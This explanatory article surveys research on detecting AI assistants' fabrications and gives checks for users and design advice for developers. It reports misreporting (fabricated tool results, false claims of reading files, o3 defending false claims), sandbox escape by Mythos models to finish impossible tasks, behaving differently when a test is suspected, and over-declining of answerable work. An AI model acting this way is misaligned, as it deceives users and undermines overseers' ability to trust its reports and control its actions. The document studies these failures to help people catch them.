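More recent work confirms that an explanation can persuade people without helping them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and others, combined interviews in which people thought aloud with a large controlled experiment. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose that second clue.

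*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the source only weakly supports the answer. One participant in the medical experiment assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it, so a link can reassure people who don't open it.

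More precise signs of doubt don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. A more structured display, which marked uncertainty at the level of relations, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seemed to treat the display as a substitute for checking.

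Hedged language helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, and if the reader notices it and has some way of finding a better answer. Even a perfectly placed "I'm not sure" would have been little use to most people in Steyvers's multiple-choice experiments, because they couldn't have worked out the right answer themselves.

### Judging one's own performance

Using an assistant may also affect how people judge their own understanding. When a task is difficult, people usually get some warning that their understanding is shaky. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers weaken this warning, especially for novices, and so encourage people to accept an answer without checking it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues whose title expresses the same worry,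 *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with help they won't have in the test. It cites an earlier study in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. This doesn't show how well those students would have spotted a wrong answer from the assistant, because judging one's own understanding is a different task.

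People may also misjudge how often they use an assistant. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy versions, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming the colour that white and black make when mixed, the figures were 20% and 38%. Anyone who knows the answer to such a question can spot a mistake at once, which they can't do when they ask for a stranger's birthday or a count of 180 contracts.

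## Checks a user can run, and what each one catches

Readers are poor at telling from the wording whether an answer is right, so a user who needs to know has to check it another way. Researchers have measured how much a user can learn from repeating a question or asking the assistant how confident it is. Most of the other checks below are supported by reasoning rather than experiments.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

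A user can ask exactly the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers. The conversations should be new because an earlier answer stays in the context window, where the model can repeat it. A product that carries memories between chats can cause the same problem.

If a model has learned a fact, it assigns nearly all the probability to replies that mean the same thing. If it hasn't, it may spread the probability over many plausible answers, so the software can pick a different one each time, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

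Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

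The simplest version of the last step is

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of the answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers all the groups.

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 |

This version needs only the counts, so a user can apply it by eye. The full version also uses the model's token probabilities, but the two worked about equally well.

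Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models, all now old, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Given random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the method identified the wrong answer by its greater spread in 79% of pairs. Asking the model to judge whether its answer was true identified it in 70%, and measuring the spread without grouping answers by meaning identified it in 69%.

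Disagreement between repeated answers doesn't show which one is wrong. When researchers asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, so someone who asked only once could have received either.

The method can also raise false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer. A person comparing them would probably not make that mistake.

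Long answers need a different approach, because two biographies of the same person can differ in what they mention without contradicting each other. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into single claims, turned each claim into questions and asked the model those questions afresh. A user can do the same with the one or two claims that matter.

Few people will ask a question ten times, and asking three times is a much weaker check. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, three attempts will all produce it 22% of the time, while ten attempts will all produce it only 0.6% of the time.

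### Answers that are wrong every time

Sebastian Farquhar described the main gap himself in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common such mistakes can be. The team, led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

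| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

HealthDay quotes Cicek as saying that several hypotheses received five answers of "true" and five of "false".

In the 2025 results, disagreement among ten answers to the same question was a useful warning, because those answers were right only about half the time. Agreement added little reassurance, since answers that all agreed were right 84% of the time (72.9 out of 86.8), compared with 80% for a single answer. About 70% of all the wrong answers concerned hypotheses that the model got wrong every time.

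Many of these errors came from answering "true" too often. GPT-5 mini correctly judged only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes the overall result as about 60% better than chance, but that assumes a guess is right half the time. The published accuracy figures imply that the research had supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that high.

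True/false questions are also hard to test with this check, because there is only one wrong answer to repeat. An invented birthday is more likely to change, because there are 364 wrong dates.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested models on open questions about trivia and science. They called an error consistent if 15 repeated answers all meant the same as the model's top answer. When errors varied, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one in 82% to 92% of pairs. For consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). This follows largely from the definition, since semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. More worryingly, varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeating a question may therefore catch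 a smaller share of errors as models improve.

A different company's assistant is more likely to expose a consistent error. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. But different models can fail on the same questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more of the six. That share fell to 14% under a provisional regrading, so the size of the overlap is very uncertain.

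Asking a second assistant doesn't help if it lacks the same data or computing power. Neither assistant has access to an unpublished birthday, for example, and if both search the web, they may find the same incorrect page.

### Asking how confident the assistant is

Asking for a percentage takes only a few seconds. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the results with

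Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models.

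Fifty of the questions were about facts that the models had no realistic way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models usually stated 25% confidence on these, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so their stated confidence reflected that they were guessing. In an ordinary conversation, nobody supplies four options, and the assistant may not mention its doubt unless asked.

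A high stated confidence is weak reassurance that an answer is right. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its folder held only the relevant documents, and somewhat overconfident when the folder also held others. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more, or about half under the provisional regrading.

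The model's confidence figure also depends on how the user presents the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured it.

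A user can apply this by opening a new conversation and writing, "I think the answer is X. How likely is that to be right?" The stated confidence should be lower and, on average, closer to the truth. However, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved the scores. Their result doesn't show that the new wording helps a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

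Asking "Are you sure?" or saying "That's wrong" is less useful than it seems, since contradiction alone may make an assistant withdraw its answer. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro held up well when challenged, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction.

### Asking whether it can do the task

A user might instead ask the assistant, before the work starts, whether it expects to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such predictions in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

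In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models generally didn't predict better, but successive Claude models did.

The second experiment offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could turn any job down. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, so a model that accepted every job would only break even. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

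In the third experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the model to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates, so "Find what is wrong with this" is probably a better follow-up than "Did this work?"

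These experiments were about skill, not access to data. A model's estimate that it can count blank cells may be correct even when it has no file to count them in. It may help to ask, "What would you need to answer this, and which of those things do you have here?" The question directs the model to its list of tools and the contents of its context window. This suggestion is based on reasoning, not on the experiments, and the reply still needs checking.

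### Why "Did you really read the file?" settles little

If a user asks the assistant whether it read the whole file, the model generates a reply from the text in its context window, as it does for any other question. The reply can be correct if the window contains the file's text or an error message. But after an answer that claims to describe the file, "Yes, I read the whole file" is a natural reply even if the model didn't read it. When questioned about its false claims about running code, OpenAI's o3 generated replies defending them.

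*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if the state it describes helped cause the report. A "yes" that the model would have written whether or not the file arrived fails this test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they don't have and can wrongly describe how they calculate.

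An assistant's reports about itself can be accurate. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models trained for a long time on a decision task learned to describe the preferences they had picked up, without being trained to describe anything. The researchers could tell models that reported accurately from those that didn't by comparing activity inside the networks, but a user can see only what the assistant writes.

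A yes-or-no question can also miss false statements mixed in with accurate ones. While Sánchez was preparing the paper on financial documents, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files and, in the same tone, three false statements about the study's design. The model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," only after Sánchez had checked the documents. A user who had asked whether the model had read the files could have received a truthful "yes" and trusted the false statements too.

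### Asking for something only access could supply

It is better to ask for evidence the assistant could hardly produce without the file. A good question has an answer that the user can confirm, that is hard to guess, and that doesn't appear in the file's name or earlier in the conversation. This check is also based on reasoning.

The order number in the last row would be a better thing to ask for than the number of rows, because 1,200 is a round number that a model could guess by luck. A model that guessed would get the last four digits of the order number right about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas it would pass a yes/no question half the time. Asking about the last row also shows whether the software cut off the end of the file. For a photograph, the user can ask about a small detail that the original question didn't mention. For a claim from the web, the user can check that a link opens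 and leads to a page containing the claim.

ConfidenceBench included similar questions, such as what the fifth word is in a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The models weren't given the book, and severe overconfidence on these questions and on spatial puzzles accounted for much of their poor calibration. A model without the text may therefore answer with a specific word, which the user can check against the page. OpenAI models and older Gemini models refused many of these questions, mostly on copyright grounds, so a refusal to quote a passage doesn't prove that the document is missing.

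Passing the test shows only that the assistant could access that detail when asked. With a long document, the retrieval system may have fetched the detail only for the test. The assistant may also have had the whole file and ignored it.

### Removing or changing the input

A user can also check whether an answer depends on a file by asking the same question in a new conversation without the file. If the assistant gives much the same answer, the file may have contributed nothing. If it says the file is missing, the original answer is somewhat more credible, because the assistant has shown it can notice a missing file. Researchers used the same comparison to study missing images, but its value as an everyday check is an inference.

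If general knowledge is enough to answer the question correctly, the answer will stay the same both times, even if the assistant read the file. Two answers can also differ by chance, so it helps to run each version twice.

Changing the input is often more informative than removing it. Suppose an assistant reports that 47 rows of the sales file have no region. The user can fill in the region for ten of those rows in a copy of the file and ask again in a new conversation. The answer should fall to 37, and a fabricated number is unlikely to fall by exactly ten. But a consistent mistake can pass this test. An assistant that overlooks six rows marked "N/A" would report 41 and then 31, if the user filled in only rows it had counted.

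### Invented names and known answers

A user can test whether an assistant makes up facts of a certain kind by asking about something that doesn't exist. Someone who wants the title of an obscure dissertation could first invent a computer scientist at the same university, search to make sure nobody has that name, and ask for the title of that person's dissertation. If a long contract ends at clause 60, the user could ask what clause 97 says. A confident answer shows that the assistant will invent this kind of detail.

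If the user asks about an invented name, a correct "I can't find that person" is less informative than a made-up answer. If other models decline unfamiliar names by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, an invented name is an easier test than a familiar one. An assistant that passes may still make up a birthday for a real researcher whose name appeared often in its training data.

The known-answer test avoids that problem by using real examples. A user who wants a stranger's dissertation title can first ask for the titles of a few colleagues' dissertations, and a user who wants 180 contracts checked can start with five they have read. The examples should be about as obscure or as long as the real task, because success on easier ones proves little. Even if the assistant succeeds on very similar examples, it may still fail the real task.

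A few successes also leave a lot of room for error. If an assistant gets all k test questions right, the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For five questions this is 45%, for ten it is 26% and for thirty about 10%. The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the kind the user cares about, but a handful of convenient examples is rarely a random sample. One failure, however, is enough to show that the assistant can't be relied on for that kind of question without further checking.

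### Reading the record

Where the interface allows it, the user can open the software's own record, rather than the model's summary, of the searches, files and code runs behind an answer. The user can then find the step that the answer depends on and read its output, since a listed step may have returned an error, as in the CSV incident. The user can also confirm that the code opened the right file and that the search results are recent enough.

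Sánchez argues that users in finance and similar fields should demand a "receipt" for each statement, meaning a pointer that someone else can follow to the exact evidence. A citation isn't enough if the cited page doesn't support the statement or the reader can't open it. Receipts would have exposed the mixture of real tables and invented explanations, because the invented parts would have had no evidence to point to.

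A long record doesn't mean the answer is good. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the models made between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many tool calls, but their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. The study didn't test whether people who read such records catch more errors, so the argument for reading them rests on reasoning alone. A record can show that the model opened the right document, but the user still has to check whether the model misread it.

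### Recomputing one result

The most direct check is to redo a small part of the work using a different method. For the sales file, a spreadsheet filter will count the blank regions in a few seconds. Some answers that take a long, hard calculation to find are quick to check. Asking the same assistant to repeat the calculation is less useful, because it may make the same mistake.

When an answer combines many small judgments, the user can check a random sample of them. If a share e of the judgments is wrong and the user checks r of them, the chance of finding at least one error is roughly

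1 − (1 − e)^r

If an assistant gives verdicts on 180 contracts and gets nine wrong, checking ten contracts would reveal an error about 40% of the time, and checking thirty about 80%. A clean sample of ten is therefore weak evidence that the total is right. The sample should come from the whole set of contracts, not from the assistant's list, which may have left some out.

### Which check to try first

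| What the assistant may lack | Quickest useful check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fact | Ask again in three new conversations | A wrong answer that the model repeats every time |
| News from after the training data ended | Open a linked report and check its date and contents | A later change that the report doesn't cover |
| An image or file | Ask for a small detail that the user can see and the assistant couldn't guess | A misreading of some other part of the image or file |
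| A working tool | Find the tool's output in the record, or open the file that the assistant says it saved | A tool that ran properly on the wrong data |
| Part of a long document | Ask for the last line and for a detail from the middle | Retrieval that finds those passages but not everything the answer needs |
| Enough computation | Recompute one result, or run a program that checks the whole answer if one exists | With a single result, mistakes in the parts that the user didn't recompute |

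## What developers and interface designers can change

Most people won't ask for the last order number in a spreadsheet unless they suspect that something is wrong. Developers can help users who don't suspect a problem by training the model to say when it can't do the job, and by changing the surrounding software to show users what was available to the model.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

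OpenAI took the first approach when it gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers can make grading more reliable by including tasks in training that they have deliberately made impossible. Suppose an ordinary grader gives one point for work that looks finished and none for admitting failure, and it accepts 5% of false claims of success. A false claim then earns 0.05 points on average, so training favours it over an admission. If the developer has made the task impossible, the grader can treat any claim of full success as false and give the point for admitting failure instead.

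On coding tasks, deceptive replies fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI found an improvement for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle it tested. But about one reply in six was still deceptive. The obstacles also resembled those in training, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on obstacles OpenAI didn't anticipate.

The gain on AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, was only nine points. The test includes questions that leave out necessary details, make no sense as posed or have no knowable answer, and gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly half of them.

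OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a question with a false premise, like conflicting evidence in AgentAbstain, produces no error message to interrupt the work.

The training also seems to have done little to reduce guessing about rare facts. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right, got 40% wrong and declined about 5%, while o3 declined almost none. A model that has learned to report a broken tool may therefore still guess at a birthday. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed much less often, declining about 52% of the same questions.

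To see whether the improvement carried over to everyday use, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the models' hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations chosen to resemble real traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, about one in five of its flags was wrong, and it missed about one in six deceptive replies. One kind of deception, leaving out sources when instructed to include them, became more common, though in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite.

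Later OpenAI models lost some of these gains, as GPT-5.2's poor results with missing charts showed. Developers therefore have to repeat such tests for every new model.

### Anthropic's tests for missing tools and missing files

Anthropic tests for the same problem with the two sets of 500 prompts mentioned earlier, one for unavailable tools and one for context, such as an attachment, that is missing. The score is the share of replies that contain no fabrication.

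| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The values in the first column fall between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then rise very sharply. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the earlier models often made up a tool call and its result, as if they had queried a real database. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

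With 500 prompts and one reply to each, scores near 90% have a margin of error of about 3 points. Opus 4.7's lead over Mythos Preview on unavailable tools is probably real, but the two-point gap on missing context could easily be due to chance. Even the best-scoring model in the first column invented something in about one reply in ten.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a broader automated audit. An AI investigator put Sonnet 5 through about 2,900 simulated investigations, most with many conversations each, and a model graded the results. One grade covers misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages, and another covers false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both, but the grades combine how severe the behaviour is with how often it occurs, so they can't be added to the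 table above.

A separate test in the same document gave the model data and a program that mishandled it, for instance by turning broken measurements into zeros. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and better than earlier models. Most commonly, the model failed by noticing the questionable step and reporting the resulting figures anyway. Training therefore has to teach models to mention problems as well as notice them.

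By September 2026, Anthropic had expanded its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best audit results of any model so far, though the company acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

An agent with an impossible task can also break the rules to finish it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. In most of them, the agent could complete the task only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A test that counted only false claims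 would miss this behaviour, because an agent that escapes can truthfully report that it finished the work. The percentages also don't show how often the models that stayed inside told the user the task was impossible.

### When a model suspects a test

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these tests themselves, chose the prompts and decided what counted as a failure. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Sonnet 5's output included suspicions of being tested in about 6% of the audit transcripts, usually in the most extreme scenarios. Help Net Security reports that this happened more often with the 5.2 models than with any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

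For missing files and tools, the effect may be modest. A request with a forgotten attachment looks much more like ordinary use than a staged fraud does, and Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. But it also found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished fully simulated conversations from real ones, so a good score in a simulation may overstate how well the model behaves in real use. Outside tests such as AgentAbstain are a useful check because the developer doesn't choose the tasks or the grading.

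### Forms with no place for "unknown"

An application can cause a model to fabricate an answer that it would have declined to give in conversation. Many applications have the model fill in a form for another program to read, rather than write prose for a person. For example, a customer-service dashboard might require a "sentiment" field that accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed". If nobody transcribed the customer's call, none of these is an honest answer.

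Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested thirteen models on inputs with exactly this problem. The main set had 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

- ordinary prose
- a form in which every field could be empty or marked "insufficient evidence"
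- a form with required fields and no such option, including a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quotation

A simple program scored the forms by checking whether the model had entered specific values. Another language model judged the prose. The table shows how often each model made up a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields only |
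|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the form most clearly. When answering in prose, it nearly always pointed out that there were no replies to describe. With the strict form, it invented a reaction every time, but it never did so when the form included an "insufficient evidence" option.

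That doesn't hold for most of the other models. Sonnet 4.6 and eight of the open models made up a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers too, so a better form would not have solved the problem. Usman concludes that all nine open models ignored the "insufficient evidence" option, but Gemma 4 26B's rate of made-up reactions fell from 100% to 60% when the option was available. Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the strict form in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't, but made up a reaction in 58% of trials when the form let it answer "insufficient evidence". The strict form may have made the lack of evidence more obvious, though the experiment doesn't test that.

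### Software that permits only valid answers

In that experiment, a model could ignore the form and reply in prose. Some software prevents this by letting the model pick only tokens that fit the form. It removes all the other tokens and scales up the probabilities of those that remain:

new p(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), with the sum taken over the permitted tokens j.

Suppose the model gives a 99.5% probability to the start of an explanation that no replies are visible, 0.3% to "mixed", and 0.1% each to "positive" and "negative". If the form permits only those three labels, the probability of "mixed" rises to 60% and the other two rise to 20% each. The dashboard then shows "mixed", without showing that almost all of the probability had gone to a different kind of answer.

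Usman tried this kind of software with five open models. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an "insufficient evidence" option, and in every trial with one. In about 200 trials, they never chose the option for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but chose it 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was. A typical result listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and marked the level of controversy as unknown. The models could therefore choose the option, but adding it to the form wasn't enough to make them use it for the more important fields.

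A second set of inputs was 20 customer-service tickets with no call transcript. GPT-5.5 always filled in the required sentiment field, for instance with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from someone who had called three times before. It never invented the customer's words, and wrote in the quotation field, which accepted any text, that no quote was available. The three Claude models made nothing up in any format. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't declining regardless of the input.

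A form with three fixed options has no room to mark "frustrated" as a guess, though it may be a reasonable one about such a customer. A manager who later counts the frustrated customers will treat the label as something a customer said.

Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem either. In an earlier version of the task, telling the models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though it worked completely for one open model, Phi-4. Each model had only ten trials, but the results are still a warning against relying on instructions alone.

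Refusing can also cause problems, because a program that expects a completed form may crash when it receives a paragraph of prose. Opus 4.8 sometimes did better by returning valid data in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A developer could offer that layout from the start. Every required field with fixed options should also have an "unknown" value, and the developer should check whether the chosen model uses it.

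*PhantomFill*, by one independent researcher, tested only two kinds of task, using invented inputs in English. The task made a large difference for Sonnet 4.6, which made up public reactions in 90% of trials with the strict form but never made up a customer's opinion.

### What the software can show without asking the model

The software around a model often has its own record of a failure. In the CSV incident, OpenClaw could have shown the Python error directly to the user as well as passing it to the model. The same goes for several other limits:

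| What the software can record | A line it could show | What the line would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An upload failed | "The sales file did not reach the assistant" | Whether any other file contains the data |
| A tool returned an error | "Command failed: python not found" | Whether the agent found another way to do the work |
| No search ran | "No web search. Training data reliable to January 2025" | Whether the answer has changed since then |
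| A search ran | "Searched today and opened four pages" | Whether those pages support the answer |
| The software cut a file short | "The assistant received pages 1–165 of 600" | Whether the model read those pages correctly |
| The software used retrieval | "The assistant received 15 of 600 pages for this answer" | Whether the relevant pages were among them |

These lines have to come from the software's own log. If the interface built them from the model's text, it could present as real an invented tool result like those earlier Claude models wrote.

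When an upload fails, the model may still answer as though the file were there, even if the software notifies the user. The software could hold the message until the user reattaches the file or chooses to continue without it. If the user continues without it, the software should tell the model that the file is missing. It should also count only the attachments that reached the model, since a false count implies that the file is there.

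Deciding when to mention the cutoff date is harder. A warning about old training data under every reply would be accurate, but people would probably stop reading it. If the warning appeared only on questions about current events, the software would have to recognise those questions, which it may have failed to do when ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. A short "No web search" label on every answer written without a search avoids that problem, and the user can open it to see the date. If the developer publishes two dates, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the label should use the earlier one, because the model's knowledge is most reliable up to that date.

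Claude already shows when a project has switched to retrieval, and Gemini warns that an upload may be too large, but neither notice shows which pages the model received for a particular answer. Error messages could also be more specific. "Unable to process this request" could mean either "The file did not arrive" or "Our policy does not allow this request", and users need to know which in order to decide what to do next.

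The software can't provide a similar record for a rare fact, because it can't look up whether the model learned it. An interface could show an estimate of confidence instead, but people can rely on the estimate rather than check the answer, as happened in the earlier experiments with marked uncertainty. A record of what the model received is stronger evidence than an estimate, but it could have the same effect. Someone who sees "The assistant received all 600 pages" may assume that its count of the contracts is right. Designers should therefore test whether a display helps people find wrong answers, since people may like it and still miss the errors.

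### The cost of declining too often

A model that earns rewards for admitting failure may start to decline work it could have done. AbstentionBench recall can't reveal this, because a model that declined everything would score 100%. A developer also needs

precision = declined questions that were unanswerable / all declined questions

and OpenAI's published result doesn't include it. Paired tests such as AgentAbstain and controls such as the complete tickets in *PhantomFill* serve the same purpose, by checking that the model still answers when it can.

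Developers' figures for "over-refusal" usually measure refusals based on policy rather than mistaken claims of inability. Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing requests that are unlikely to cause harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused harmless requests, but this doesn't show how often the model wrongly claimed that it couldn't read a file.

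Sonnet 5 illustrates the trade-off on factual questions. It declined 26.6% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience test, more than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and the share of questions Mythos 5 got right are approximate because they are derived from published net scores and error rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
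| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73% | 21% | 6% |

Sonnet 5 declined about 11 points more often than Sonnet 4.6, and gave about 8 points fewer wrong answers and about 2 points fewer right ones. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes. Better judgment may not be the only cause, though, because Anthropic had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy and says this may partly explain the results. Mythos 5 gave fewer wrong answers than either Sonnet model while declining far less often, because it knew more.

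These totals don't show which of the declined questions Sonnet 5 could have answered. A developer could estimate this by asking those questions again and telling the model to give its best guess. If most of the guesses were right, the model was declining too often.

Whether extra caution is worthwhile also depends on how often people make impossible requests. Let u be the share of requests that are impossible. Suppose a change in training lowers the rate of fabrication on those requests by a, and raises the rate of over-declining on all the others by b. If a fabrication does F times as much harm as an unnecessary decline, the change helps when

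u × a × F > (1 − u) × b

Ahmed and colleagues' training on black and wrong images cut fabrications by 39 percentage points but raised over-declining by 20. If both errors are equally harmful, the training does more good than harm only when more than 34% of questions come with an unsuitable image. If a fabrication is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 5%, and at fifty times it is about 1%. That much caution would be easier to justify in a tool for reading X-rays than in an app for captioning holiday photographs.

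A test made up entirely of impossible tasks sets u at 100%, so any reduction in fabrication looks worthwhile. In everyday use, most files probably do arrive, and a small rise in over-declining can affect more people than the accompanying drop in fabrication. For missing files, the software can avoid this trade-off by checking whether the file arrived before the model replies, which removes the reason to decline requests whose files did arrive. This check can't detect that a user attached the wrong patient's X-ray. Developers still have to rely on training or a separate detector for that, and both produce false alarms.
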